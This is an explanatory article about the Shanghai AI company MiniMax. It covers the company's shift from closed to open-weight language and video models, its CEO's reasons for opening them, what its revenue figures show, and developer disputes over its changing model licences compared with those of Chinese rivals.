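# MiniMax's move to open-weight models and the reasons for it

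## How MiniMax went from closed to open models

MiniMax is an artificial intelligence company in Shanghai. It trains large language models, which write text and computer code, and models that make video, images, speech and music. For its first three years it kept its language models closed, so people could use them only through the company's apps, a paid connection to its servers, or a private contract. On 15 January 2025 it published the weights of a model family called MiniMax-01. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. MiniMax has since published the weights of most of its main models.

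Yan Junjie, the chairman and chief executive, founded MiniMax with Yun Yeyi. Yan had been a vice-president of SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, and chief technology officer of its smart-city business, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The founding date is usually given as December 2021, as in Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*. In its draft prospectus, however, MiniMax described itself as founded in 2022, and said that its Cayman Islands parent was incorporated on 30 June 2021 and that research began in January 2022.

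MiniMax's best-known products are apps. Talkie, which launched in June 2023, lets people chat with AI characters, and Xingye is the version for mainland China. Hailuo AI, released in August 2024, generates video. MiniMax's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026. The company's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports revenue of US$79.0 million for 2025, 73% of it from outside mainland China, and research spending of US$252.8 million. Apps brought in about two thirds of the revenue.

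### Selling the closed models

MiniMax named its early language models abab. The first came out in April 2022, for use inside the company's own products. An outside customer first signed up for the API in May 2023, the same month that abab5.5 launched. An API is a paid connection through which other software can use a model running on someone else's computers. (MiniMax calls this business its Open Platform, a name that has nothing to do with open weights.)

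MiniMax released abab6, which had a mixture-of-experts design, in January 2024. Such a model consists of many sub-networks, called "experts", and only a few of them run for any given piece of text. These models therefore have two sizes: the total parameter count, which covers all the weights, and the active count, which covers only the weights in use. MiniMax's *The General Large Language Model abab6.5 Series* (2024) reports "a trillion parameters" for abab6's successor, abab6.5, but gives no active count.

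API customers paid by the token, a chunk of text usually no longer than a word. Businesses with steadier needs could pay for computing capacity that MiniMax reserved for them. MiniMax also licensed models to customers who wanted to run them on their own systems, so customers could get copies of the closed weights, but only under a contract.

MiniMax's business was still small just before it moved to open models, and most of its revenue came from its apps rather than from selling access to its models. In 2024 it earned US$30.5 million. Talkie and Xingye brought in US$19.5 million of that, three quarters of it from advertising. The API and other enterprise services brought in US$8.7 million, and only about 700 customers spent US$50 or more on API calls.

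MiniMax's last abab model seems to have become its first open one. At a partner event in 2024, the company promised an abab 7 that would combine mixture-of-experts with "linear attention", which needs less computation to handle long texts. A preview followed on 6 November 2024. MiniMax's *The General Large Language Model abab7-preview* (2024) invited API inquiries by email and described the official version as being in beta testing. Ten weeks later, the company released MiniMax-01, which used the same two techniques and had downloadable weights. The prospectus lists abab6 and MiniMax-Text-01 as milestones, but not abab7. MiniMax may well have decided late in the model's development to publish its weights, though the overlap in design is only circumstantial evidence.

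### What changes when the weights are public

The maker of a closed model sees every request, sets the price, and can cut off a user or replace the model overnight. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up most of these powers.

Other people can now run the model, and companies that had no part in training it, called hosting providers, can sell access to it. They can charge less than the original maker, unless the licence forbids it. The chip maker NVIDIA put M2.7 on its developer site on 11 April 2026, the same date that its *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) gives for the release of the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model files.

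They can also alter the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to change what it does. MiniMax built the largest component of its Music 3.0 model this way, starting from Qwen3.5-8B, a language model from the Chinese internet company Alibaba, according to MiniMax's announcement as copied in Releasebot's *MiniMax Release Notes* (2026).

In practice, only people who have servers, or the money to rent them, can run these models at full size. All of the weights have to be stored where the computer can reach them quickly, even though few are active at once. At one byte per weight, a common format, M2 takes up about 230 gigabytes, and M4 would take up about 2.7 terabytes.

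A release is also permanent. MiniMax can delete its own copy of the files or publish an improved version, but it cannot patch or recall the copies other people have downloaded. A licence gives it weaker control, because it only restrains people who fear a lawsuit. When MiniMax released its video model H3 on terms that excluded several countries, a commenter on Hugging Face wrote that "nothing actually stops users in the sanctioned countries from downloading it", and expected only companies to comply.

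Companies often call any model with public weights "open source". Strictly, the term means that anyone may use, change and share the work for any purpose, including a commercial one, while "open-weight" means only that the weights can be downloaded. MiniMax has used both terms for M1, introducing it as the first "open-source" reasoning model of its kind on its website and as the first "open-weight" one on the code-sharing site GitHub. "Open-weight" is more accurate for much of what the company has released. For M2.5, the European Open Source AI Index, a university-backed project that grades models on openness, found public weights but no training code. It also found a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, has not approved the modified version.

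### The first release and its rivals

MiniMax-01 consisted of a language model, MiniMax-Text-01, and a version that could also read images, MiniMax-VL-01. MiniMax (2025) put the complete weights of both on GitHub and promised to upload later updates there. It kept selling the same models through its API, at US$0.20 per million input tokens and US$1.10 per million output tokens.

The technical novelty was in the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates each piece of a text to the others. In the standard design, the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. MiniMax used a linear version, in which computation grows roughly in proportion to length, in seven of every eight layers. The company reported a maximum input of 4 million tokens, 20 to 32 times that of other leading models.

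Within about ten days that same month, MiniMax also introduced a video model, S2V-01, and a speech model, T2A-01, but it did not publish the weights of either.

DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, published the weights of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion total parameters, on 26 December 2024, about three weeks before MiniMax-01 came out. Its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, followed on 20 January 2025, five days after MiniMax-01. V3 could have influenced MiniMax's decision to open its model, but R1, which made DeepSeek famous around the world, came too late to do so.

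The Chinese press groups MiniMax with five other start-ups as the "AI tigers" (or "dragons"), and in early 2025 the others stood in quite different places:

- Zhipu had published smaller models since ChatGLM-6B in March 2023, but sold its flagship GLM-4 only as a service.
- Baichuan had opened small models in 2023 and kept its larger ones closed.
- 01.AI had published Yi-34B in November 2023, then held back its stronger Yi-Large and Yi-Lightning.
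- Moonshot kept its Kimi models closed. It launched Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, with a technical paper and no weights, and did not open a flagship until Kimi K2 in July 2025.
- StepFun's main language models were closed. In February 2025 it published a video model and a voice model.

Alibaba, much larger than any of them, had released the weights for Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters in September 2024. It offered its strongest model, Qwen2.5-Max, only through an API.

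Companies commonly gave away their small models and sold their largest, but MiniMax gave away its largest. Of the companies above, only DeepSeek had published a model of that size. Moving from closed to open was also unusual. KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* (2025) notes that companies far more commonly move from open to closed, as OpenAI did.

### From M1 to M4

On 16 June 2025, MiniMax released M1, a reasoning model built on MiniMax-Text-01 (MiniMax, 2025). The complete weights were available at launch, and two widely used open-source projects, vLLM and Transformers, could already run them.

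MiniMax released M2 on 27 October 2025, according to Caixin's *MiniMax Unveils M2 Model to Compete on Speed and Cost* (2025), and again offered the weights for download at launch. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* lists M2 as half the size of M1, with about a fifth as many parameters in use at a time. This made it far cheaper for outsiders to run. M2.1 followed before the end of the year and M2.5 on 12 February 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware and models, found that the Hugging Face repository for M2.5 was created on launch day.

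With M2.7, MiniMax began releasing weights after a model's launch. It announced M2.7 on 18 March 2026 and released the weights more than three weeks later, on 11 April according to NVIDIA. (Dataconomy gives 12 April, perhaps because of time zones.) M3 went on sale through the API on 1 June, and the company's leaders promised the weights within about ten days, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax M3 debuts, eclipsing GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro*. MiniMax released them that month. The wait was shortest for M3.1 Flash, a faster and cheaper model. MiniMax launched it on 19 October and released the weights on 23 October, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026).

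MiniMax kept its video, speech, music and image models closed for much longer. An entry on the reference site systems-analysis.ru, written before the weights of the video model H3 were released, described all four families as available through MiniMax's products but not as downloads. MiniMax launched H3 on 31 July 2026 and said it would open the weights "in the coming days". It did, but left out the part of the system that produces the full 2K resolution and the part that translates a user's prompt and reference material into the structured form the model uses. People who run H3 on their own machines therefore get at most 768p video and have to put their prompts and reference material into that form themselves, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*. Music 3.0 launched in July, and MiniMax presented it as an open-weight model on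 13 August. An image model, H3-Image, had open weights from its launch on 11 November.

M4 is the largest model MiniMax has announced, with more than six times the total parameters of M3. The company launched it on 3 December 2026, according to Liu's *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (Yicai, 2026). For now it is available only through the API and MiniMax's coding product. The company plans to publish the weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

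| Model | Launch | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abab6.5 | 17 April 2024 | about 1 trillion | not stated | closed | MiniMax |
| abab7-preview | 6 November 2024 | not stated | not stated | closed | MiniMax |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 15 January 2025 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | open at launch | MiniMax |
| M1 | 16 June 2025 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | open at launch | MiniMax |
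| M2 | 27 October 2025 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | open at launch | Raschka |
| M2.5 | 12 February 2026 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | open at launch | SemiAnalysis |
| M2.7 | 18 March 2026 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | opened 11 April 2026 | SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA |
| M3 | 1 June 2026 | about 428 billion | about 23 billion | opened later in June 2026 | MiniMax |
| H3 (video) | 31 July 2026 | 33 billion | not stated | opened later, two parts still closed | The Decoder |
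| M3.1 Flash | 19 October 2026 | 428 billion | not stated | opened 23 October 2026 | TechNode |
| M4 | 3 December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | not yet published | MiniMax |

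## The case for opening the weights

Yan Junjie has made the case for open weights mainly in two interviews, almost two years apart. The first was with LatePost, a Chinese business publication, in January 2025, the month of MiniMax's first open release. He said, in KrASIA's translation, that if the company had to start over it "would have gone open source on day one". Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, gives a longer version of the remark, in which he blames the delay on his inexperience as a first-time founder.

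The second interview was for *Invest in Progress*, a podcast run by the British investment trust Scottish Mortgage, which published it on 3 November 2026. Yan promised to keep releasing open models until the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The setting was friendly, as both Yan and his interviewer, the fund manager Lawrence Burns, had a financial interest in the strategy. According to 钛媒体's *下跌周期中的MinMax*, a Chinese account of the conversation, Scottish Mortgage put about £20 million into MiniMax's listing, recovered about £40 million by selling some of the shares, and still holds about £20 million worth. MiniMax's share price had by then fallen from HK$1,330 to HK$156 (汤, 2026, *MiniMax创始人罕见访谈*).

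### Reputation and research

In an early 2025 interview, Yan talked more about technology than sales. He said MiniMax had to build a "technology brand" because technical progress drives the industry more than anything else.

He also thought Chinese AI companies were badly mistaken in believing that more users would make their models improve faster, and were spending enormous sums on buying traffic as a result. If he is right, MiniMax had more to learn from researchers who would examine its models closely than from another million people chatting on Talkie. An open release lets the company reach those researchers without paying for advertising. Turing Post describes the aim as faster feedback and closer outside scrutiny. That scrutiny also puts pressure on the company, since anyone with enough computing power can check its claims about an open model.

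A good technical reputation should also help MiniMax hire. The company had only 568 full-time employees in June 2026, and 钛媒体 reports that it prefers to train its own people rather than pay high prices for other companies' staff. In July 2026, Yan pledged 5% of his shares to staff and open source and said he would take no salary until AGI (Dina, 2026, *MiniMax raises $2bn as its CEO forgoes pay until AGI*). The pledge and the forgone salary are at least a sign that he is serious.

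Turing Post also reports a more defensive argument from Yan, who compares AI companies to phone makers. Apple can keep iOS closed because it controls the relationship with its customers, while other phone makers do better by sharing Android, which is open. Yan thinks an AI company without a clear lead is like those other phone makers and has little choice but to open its models. Rival models soon become about equally good, he says, while a community of developers takes much longer to build.

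By his own account, MiniMax does not have a clear lead. In December 2025 he told Burns that the best Chinese models reached about 95% of the performance of the best American ones at a tenth of the cost. On the podcast he said that the last 5% might be harder than the first 95%. The phone argument therefore fits MiniMax's current position but would give the company no reason to keep its weights open if it took the lead.

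### Outside developers and paying customers

By the second interview, Yan had an example, the video model H3. 字母榜's *闫俊杰最新访谈* (2026), the fullest account of the podcast, reports his view that the developer community can continue work that MiniMax cannot finish. The American company fal.ai trained H3 further and produced H3 Max, which Yan said could make five seconds of video in three seconds. Because that is faster than playback, a developer could build a round-the-clock AI broadcast that shows whatever its viewers ask for. MiniMax learns from such experiments what its model can do and where it falls short, and Yan considers this the most direct way that openness benefits research.

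There is some independent evidence that outsiders moved quickly. Two days after MiniMax released H3, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, described a version for Apple's chips that he had running on his laptop.

Yan's next reason is that some businesses and government bodies want to adapt a model to their needs and run it on their own machines, rather than send their data to someone else's servers. Open weights allow this, as did the private licences under which MiniMax used to supply its closed models. But with open weights, a customer can also try the model, and perhaps adopt it, before talking to a salesperson.

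MiniMax gives away its model weights and earns money by selling API access to the models. Most developers would rather pay for that access than for their own servers. Yan calls openness a catalyst for commercial success but says it does not replace the work of selling.

They can pay a hosting provider instead, though, so another of Yan's claims is important to the case. He says AI companies will become profitable by lowering the cost of inference, which means running a finished model, rather than by raising prices. Cheaper inference also helps with training, because in reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and each attempt uses computing power. If MiniMax can run its own models more cheaply than anyone else, it can publish the weights and still keep most of the customers, but otherwise openness helps its competitors.

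### Who should own AGI

The last reason is moral. Yan said on the podcast that AGI is too important to belong to any single company, country or organisation. In his view, the people who use, build on and study the models all contribute to them, and so should share in what the models can do. He ties this to the company's slogan, "Intelligence with everyone", and insists on "with" rather than "for". He had already raised this theme in a speech in Shanghai in July 2025, which MiniMax (2025) published under the title "Everyone's AI".

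Unlike the other reasons, this one would still hold if openness lost money. People worried about misuse also reject it more directly than the others. It fits awkwardly with Yan's promise to release open models until AGI, which he defines as AI that can develop new theories, so that scientific breakthroughs come mainly from AI. The promise doesn't cover AGI itself, the system he says should belong to everyone.

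MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives shareholders a more practical reason for releasing H3 openly, presenting the release as a way of "widening the paths for enterprise deployment and developer innovation".

### How far DeepSeek caused the change

DeepSeek-R1 came out too late to have prompted MiniMax's first open release. DeepSeek-V3 could have prompted it, since it came out about three weeks before the release and a company can decide quickly to publish weights. But MiniMax published a 68-page technical paper on the same day as the weights. That paper would have been hard to write from scratch in three weeks, although it could have begun as a paper about a closed model.

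An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2, may have mattered more. DeepSeek released it in May 2024, also with open weights, and cut its API price to as little as 1 yuan (US$0.14) per million tokens. KrASIA reports that ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and others rushed to respond. Yan therefore had more than half a year to watch a small laboratory with open models unsettle the Chinese market. Turing Post describes MiniMax's change as gradual, over 2024 and 2025, which fits this explanation better than it fits a sudden reaction to V3. But this evidence is also circumstantial, and in November 2024 MiniMax was still offering abab7-preview only through its API.

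R1 better explains why MiniMax kept releasing open models. It showed that an open release could make a Chinese laboratory famous around the world, and MiniMax's next big language model, M1, was an open reasoning model like R1. The former Hugging Face employee Tiezhen Wang discusses how DeepSeek changed the commercial logic of open source for Chinese laboratories, including MiniMax, in *The reasons to open-source and the future of AI bootstrapping* (2026), a podcast episode from Differentiated Understanding. Once Moonshot had also opened its flagship, a closed MiniMax model would have had to compete with good free models from its closest rivals.

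The opening of MiniMax's video models is harder to attribute to R1. MiniMax kept them closed for eighteen months after R1 appeared, and ByteDance still keeps its video model, Seedance, closed. When Burns asked how MiniMax could compete with companies as rich as ByteDance and Alibaba, openness was part of Yan's answer. That sounds more like the phone argument than imitation of DeepSeek.

### How widely people use the open models

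According to figures Yan gave on the podcast, H3 had about 25 million downloads in a month, and developers released about 300 open models based on it within two weeks.

Neither is a count of users. A download counter records requests for files, so a company that installs the model on a thousand servers can add a thousand to the total, and someone who downloads it out of curiosity counts as much as someone who builds a product on it. The number of derived models is better evidence because somebody had to do some work for each, but the amount of work varies a lot. The count can include both H3 Max, which took further training, and the version that Willison ran, which was a conversion of the same model to a smaller number format.

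In a call transcribed in Futu's *MINIMAX Full-Year 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast* (2026), Yan told investors that the language model M2 was the first Chinese model to exceed 50 billion tokens in a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models and publishes rankings of their use. He said M2.5 had led those rankings for two weeks in a row. He added that Google, Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's AWS and Fireworks AI had deployed MiniMax's models, and that the note-taking app Notion had just added M2.5 as its first open-source option.

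The use of MiniMax's models on OpenRouter is probably the best evidence that openness itself brought in users, since open weights make it much easier for other companies to host a model. It is weaker evidence about income, because OpenRouter's token total for a model covers every company that serves it, and MiniMax may have earned nothing from some of those tokens.

### What the revenue figures can and cannot show

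MiniMax's revenue was US$116.6 million in the first half of 2026, up 283.1% from a year earlier. The API platform and other enterprise services supplied 63.4% of it, compared with 30.3% a year before. MiniMax had already published open weights in the earlier period, so these figures do not compare its business before and after the move and are not strong evidence for openness.

A longer series helps a little. The table's figures for the second half of 2025 are the full-year totals minus the first-half figures.

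| Period | API and enterprise revenue | App revenue | Main language models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, full year | $8.7 million | $21.8 million | abab6, abab6.5 (closed) |
| First half of 2025 | $9.2 million | $21.2 million | MiniMax-01, M1 (open) |
| Second half of 2025 | about $17 million | about $32 million | M2, M2.1 (open) |
| First half of 2026 | $73.9 million | $42.6 million | M2.5, M2.7, M3 (open) |

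In its first six months with open models, MiniMax earned slightly more from API and enterprise customers than in all of 2024. That is consistent with Yan's case, but the big jump in this revenue came a year later, after several new models. The category also covers closed models. Text, video and audio models all power the API platform, according to MiniMax's draft prospectus, and the video and speech models were closed throughout these periods.

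Yan first announced on 26 August 2026, before the month had ended, that MiniMax's annual run rate for August was more than $800 million. The figure for February was just over $150 million. A run rate is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so August's revenue would be about $67 million, more than half of what MiniMax earned in the previous six months. As a projection of annual revenue, the run rate will be too high if customers leave and too low if growth continues.

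August was also the first full month after H3's launch, but M3 had gone on sale in June. About 80% of the run rate came from business customers, according to 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026), which doesn't split the figure between language and video. H3 came out a month after the first half ended, so it cannot have contributed to the first-half results.

Low prices could explain much of the growth. Yan said that M2.5 could run continuously for an hour, at 100 tokens a second, for one US dollar. In August he set out a plan to cut M3.1's inference cost to about a third of M3's at launch, and to attract more users by passing on the saving in lower prices. The Standard's *Chinas MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* attributes the growth to demand for "cheaper, open-source-based models". Low prices and openness are hard to separate as causes, because hosting providers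 that compete to serve an open model also push its price down.

The models were getting better, too. Average daily use of the M2 series, measured in tokens, rose more than sixfold between December 2025 and February 2026. MiniMax published the weights of M2, M2.1 and M2.5 at launch, so its policy on openness stayed the same and something else must have driven the rise, most likely better models or growing demand for AI that writes code. Openness may well have helped each model spread, but that was also true before the rise. *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, stresses the low cost and coding performance that developers got with M2 alongside its open weights.

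Overseas apps, MiniMax's original business, account for less of the revenue growth. App revenue doubled, partly because of the video app Hailuo AI, but the gain was only about a quarter of the total increase. Revenue from outside mainland China more than tripled, to US$70.8 million, yet its share of the total fell from 71.8% to 60.8% because sales in China grew even faster.

MiniMax attributes the growth in API and enterprise revenue to more paying users, more API calls and the quick adoption of its Token Plan subscription, and does not mention open weights. Sales of models that MiniMax offered before publishing their weights would be better evidence of the effect of open releases. M2.7, for example, was available only from MiniMax for more than three weeks before its weights were published on 11 April. Daily API sales before and after that date would show whether the open release brought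 in customers or sent them to cheaper hosts.

This growth has not yet made MiniMax profitable. Its adjusted loss, which excludes share-based pay, listing costs and changes in the value of some financial instruments, was US$293.0 million in the first half of 2026, more than double the year before. Most of that reflects research spending of US$296.9 million, which MiniMax would also need with closed models. Gross margin is a better guide to the business model because it compares revenue with the direct cost of providing the service. It was 17.9%, up from 12.1% a year earlier but well below the roughly 34% for the second half of 2025, calculated by subtracting the first half from the full year. MiniMax therefore kept a smaller share of each dollar of revenue as API sales grew rapidly. Yan's case depends on inference costs falling faster than prices, which was not yet happening in early 2026.

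## The case for keeping commercial control

A hosting provider can charge less than MiniMax because it does not have to recover the cost of training the model. *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, says that by the spring of 2026 the cloud businesses of ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu were selling cheap coding subscriptions that ran on open models, and taking API customers from the companies that had trained those models.

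Badly run copies can also damage a model's reputation. Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, complained that services kept offering the company's models under their own names but running them poorly. Some hosts had quantized the weights too aggressively, storing them less precisely to save memory. Others formatted prompts wrongly or quietly substituted another model. In a post that a developer quoted on MiniMax's Hugging Face page for M2.7, Lee wrote that customers decided MiniMax's models were mediocre and that the hosts that ran them properly went unnoticed.

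A quality standard would deal with careless hosts, but it would not stop a competent host from undercutting MiniMax on price. The better that host runs the model, the more business it takes from MiniMax.

### How the licences changed

MiniMax's first open release, MiniMax-01, already had commercial limits. Its custom licence let companies use the model for free unless their products had more than 100 million monthly users when the model was released. Those companies needed permission, which MiniMax could refuse. Anyone who built a product on the model had to display "Built with MiniMax AI", and nobody could use the model or its outputs to improve another large language model. A developer pointed out in a Hugging Face post, *Consider making Minimax Text free software, as license is proprietary*, that DeepSeek, Alibaba and others released models as free software.

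M1 had the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use with no limit on users and no duty to display a name (Laurent, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses*). MiniMax labelled M2 with the similarly permissive MIT licence, but after the release, *Update LICENSE* (rogeryoungh) changed the label to "modified MIT". The small modification required very large commercial users to display the model's name. In *YES!!*, the developer CyborgPaloma, who had praised the original choice, was upset that MiniMax made the change without announcing it.

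With M2.5, all commercial users had to display the name, according to *MiniMax-M2.5 Released* (2026). A separate model licence from MiniMax (2026) let people use the weights for free but banned nine kinds of use, including any military purpose. M2.7's licence then prohibited commercial use without permission, and M3's relaxed that rule for smaller businesses. The video model H3 has a similar revenue limit, according to the hosting company Atlas Cloud, and its licence also excludes some of the world's largest markets.

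| Model | Commercial use | Attribution | Threshold | Banned uses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | free below the threshold, by permission above it | "Built with MiniMax AI" | 100 million monthly users at release | nine, including military; also improving other language models | MiniMax |
| M1 | free | no display | none | none | Laurent |
| M2 | free | "MiniMax M2" in the interface, above the threshold only | 100 million monthly users or $30 million annual recurring revenue | none | Laurent |
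| M2.5 | free | "MiniMax M2.5" in the interface | none | nine, including military | MiniMax; *MiniMax-M2.5 Released* |
| M2.7 | only with prior written authorization | "Built with MiniMax M2.7" | none | five, including military | MiniMax |
| M3 | one-time notice below the threshold, authorization above it | "Built with MiniMax M3" | $20 million yearly revenue | the same five | Hugging Face |
| H3 | free below the threshold, authorization above it | "MiniMax H3" in the interface | $20 million yearly revenue | any use in the EU, UK, South Korea or US without a separate licence | Atlas Cloud |

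### The M2.7 dispute

About six hours before MiniMax released the weights of M2.7 in April 2026, the model's files still included a much looser licence, which developers found in the public record of changes. MiniMax had licensed the code under the MIT licence, with the added condition that commercial products must display "MiniMax M2.7". A second file covered the model itself and probably resembled the M2.5 model licence.

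The replacement text was headed "Non-Commercial License". It followed the MIT wording closely but allowed use only for "non-commercial purposes", where MIT allows use "without restriction", and it omitted the right to sell copies. Commercial use required prior written authorization from MiniMax.

The definition of commercial use was very broad, covering any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Its explicitly non-exhaustive examples were charging for a product or service that relies on the model, using an API to the model to support a commercial product, and deploying a fine-tuned version for a commercial purpose.

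MiniMax still called this a "modified MIT" licence, and the label caused much of the anger. One developer, in a thread on MiniMax's page for the model, described it as "source available with a leash". "Source-available" usually describes work that people can download and inspect but need permission to use in certain ways. Another developer wrote that he had no objection to proprietary models, only to advertising one as open source. In an NVIDIA forum thread, *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)*, one poster warned people to read the terms carefully before using M2.7. Others thought the critics ungrateful, since MiniMax was giving researchers a model that had cost millions of dollars.

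Lee conceded the point about the label and said he had already changed it. He described the licence as an attempt to balance open-source values with "business sustainability". He also said that MiniMax's staff had disagreed about whether to open the model at all, and that he had pushed for the release and this licence was the best outcome he could get. He warned that if developers responded with "mass backlash", the colleagues who had opposed the release would use the thread as evidence against the next one.

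Lee was trying to calm his critics, and he did not say who the opponents were or give their reasons. But the admission was awkward to make in public, which makes it more believable, and it shows that not everyone inside the company shared Yan's enthusiasm for openness. The backlash did not have the effect Lee feared. MiniMax opened M3 two months later on easier terms, and developers on Hugging Face thanked the company for listening.

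One alternative the critics proposed was for MiniMax to protect its name instead of restricting the model. Anyone could host M2.7, but only hosts that met MiniMax's standards for precision, input length and speed could call it "MiniMax". This would address Lee's complaint about bad copies better than his own licence does, since the licence requires every authorized host to advertise the name. It would not help MiniMax against a cheap host that runs the model well.

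Another suggestion was the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), a standard open-source licence. It requires anyone who modifies a program and offers it over a network to share the modified source. A host that runs an unmodified model would have almost nothing to share, so the AGPL would do little to protect MiniMax's sales. The same developer had a more promising idea, which was to combine a fully open licence with a paid one for large commercial users, perhaps those with more than 50 employees. M3's revenue threshold takes a similar approach, but without the fully open licence.

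After the dispute, MiniMax (2026) added a fifth clause to the M2.7 licence, expressly permitting personal use, including coding on one's own machines, and non-commercial research by universities and non-profit organisations. It did not change the definition of commercial use or the need for authorization.

An undated TokenFeed report, apparently from around June 2026, describes a similar clarification but says it applied to M1. According to the report, individuals could use the model however they liked, even in commercial products, but every company had to contact MiniMax first. Those terms fit the revised M2.7 licence. They do not fit M1, which had an Apache licence, or M3, whose terms depend on revenue rather than on whether the user is a company. The report also wrongly calls Lee the chief executive, so a mistake about the model would not be surprising.

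### A hobbyist, a start-up and a host

Both the revised M2.7 licence and the M3 licence allow a hobbyist to run the model at home to write a free game. Lee said personal use was free with "no strings attached", which is not quite right, because the list of banned uses applies to everyone and anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence.

TokenFeed reports Lee's position as being that an individual could sell the game without a licence, but the M2.7 text is much stricter. Its fifth clause permits "development of applications" as a personal use but does not mention selling them, and its third clause prohibits commercial use without authorization. Under M3, a hobbyist selling the game would send MiniMax one email and put "Built with MiniMax M3" on a website or in the documentation.

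A start-up might run the model on its own servers to write accounting software, which it then sells. The software neither contains the model nor connects to it, but the start-up is still using the model for commercial advantage. On a literal reading of the M2.7 licence, it therefore needs authorization, and the clause on personal use does not cover companies. Lee said that coding with a self-hosted copy was "absolutely allowed and free", according to Old Zhang's AI Learning. He also told businesses to contact MiniMax, and said that they would not necessarily have to pay. A careful lawyer would go by the licence, which guarantees neither free permission nor a reply.

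Some developers went further and argued that if someone fixed a bug in Linux with M2.7, every company using Linux would be running illegal code. This seems unlikely, because the licence restricts use of the model and works derived from it, and does not mention the code that the model writes. The restriction could apply to other people's products only if a court treated that code as derived from the weights.

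The M3 licence, published on Hugging Face, keeps the same definition of commercial use, so the start-up probably still falls under it. If its products earn no more than $20 million a year, it only has to send the one-time notice and display the attribution. One developer complained that the definition was still ambiguous, since many people believed it applied only to companies selling the model as a service. NVIDIA seems to have taken a cautious view. Its *MiniMax-M2.5 Overview* describes M2.5 as ready for commercial use, but its page for MiniMax-M3 describes M3 only as ready for non-commercial use.

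Hosting providers of any size need authorization to offer M2.7. Ollama, which makes software for running models and also sells a cloud service, obtained a commercial licence before offering the model, according to Old Zhang's AI Learning.

The M3 licence lets a small host start selling access after sending one email. The host can charge less than MiniMax and run the model badly, yet it has to display MiniMax's name. A large cloud company might also avoid needing authorization, because the $20 million threshold applies to revenue from products that use M3, and the company could argue that its M3 service earns less than that. The licence therefore gives up most of the protection against bad copies, which was the reason Lee had stressed for keeping commercial control, but still requires authorization for the hosts that earn the most from M3.

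### Where H3's licence does not apply

H3's licence excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. According to Atlas Cloud, the exclusion also covers the videos H3 makes, so a company that ran the model on a server in Frankfurt would have no right to use them.

MiniMax's *Q&A About License* gives legal reasons for the restriction. Rules on AI-generated video are unsettled in the restricted places, and Hollywood studios are in a copyright dispute with MiniMax in the United States. MiniMax sells API access to H3 everywhere because it can block unlawful requests on its own servers. The company describes the restriction as temporary and promises to announce licence changes rather than make them silently, which is sensible after M2 and M2.7.

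People in the excluded places can apply for a licence, which MiniMax says it grants after reviewing their plans and safeguards. But Lee told one developer who asked that applicants would get access automatically. Another developer pointed out that the form required a company name, which hobbyists don't have. If approval is automatic, MiniMax gets a record of who has promised to comply but doesn't check anyone's safeguards.

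MiniMax faces a real legal risk, but the exclusion also benefits it commercially. In four rich markets, customers can buy MiniMax's API immediately but need permission to run H3 themselves. The American company behind H3 Max, fal.ai, would also have needed that permission.

MiniMax also sells H3 licences through Comfy, which makes software for generating images and video. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026) says anyone who runs H3 locally for commercial work needs a licence, while Atlas Cloud says commercial use is free below $20 million in revenue. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Comfy resells the licences and Atlas Cloud sells hosted access as a way to avoid needing one. Comfy's licences let a studio fine-tune H3 and use the results in client work, but not sell access to the model.

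### What rivals allow

Moonshot has moved in the same direction as MiniMax. Its Kimi K2 licence only required very large users to display the model's name. The licence for Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, is stricter and no longer called "modified MIT", as Willison (2026) noted. Under the licence on Hugging Face, a company that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates earn a combined total of more than $20 million over any twelve months. Interconnected, a newsletter, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

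Zhipu has gone the other way. It used to require commercial users of its GLM-4-9B model to register, but it released GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 under the plain MIT licence, and its flagship GLM-5.2 had the same licence in June 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek used a custom licence for V3 and switched to MIT with R1. Brand and Lambert (2026) write in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that this switch led many Chinese companies to adopt MIT or Apache licences in 2025, and that Western companies have been adopting open licences in 2026.

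Alibaba dropped the 100-million-user limit that it had placed on its largest Qwen2.5 model and released the Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0. But it has kept some newer models, such as Qwen3.6-Plus, available only through its API, which protects it from other hosts more completely than any licence could.

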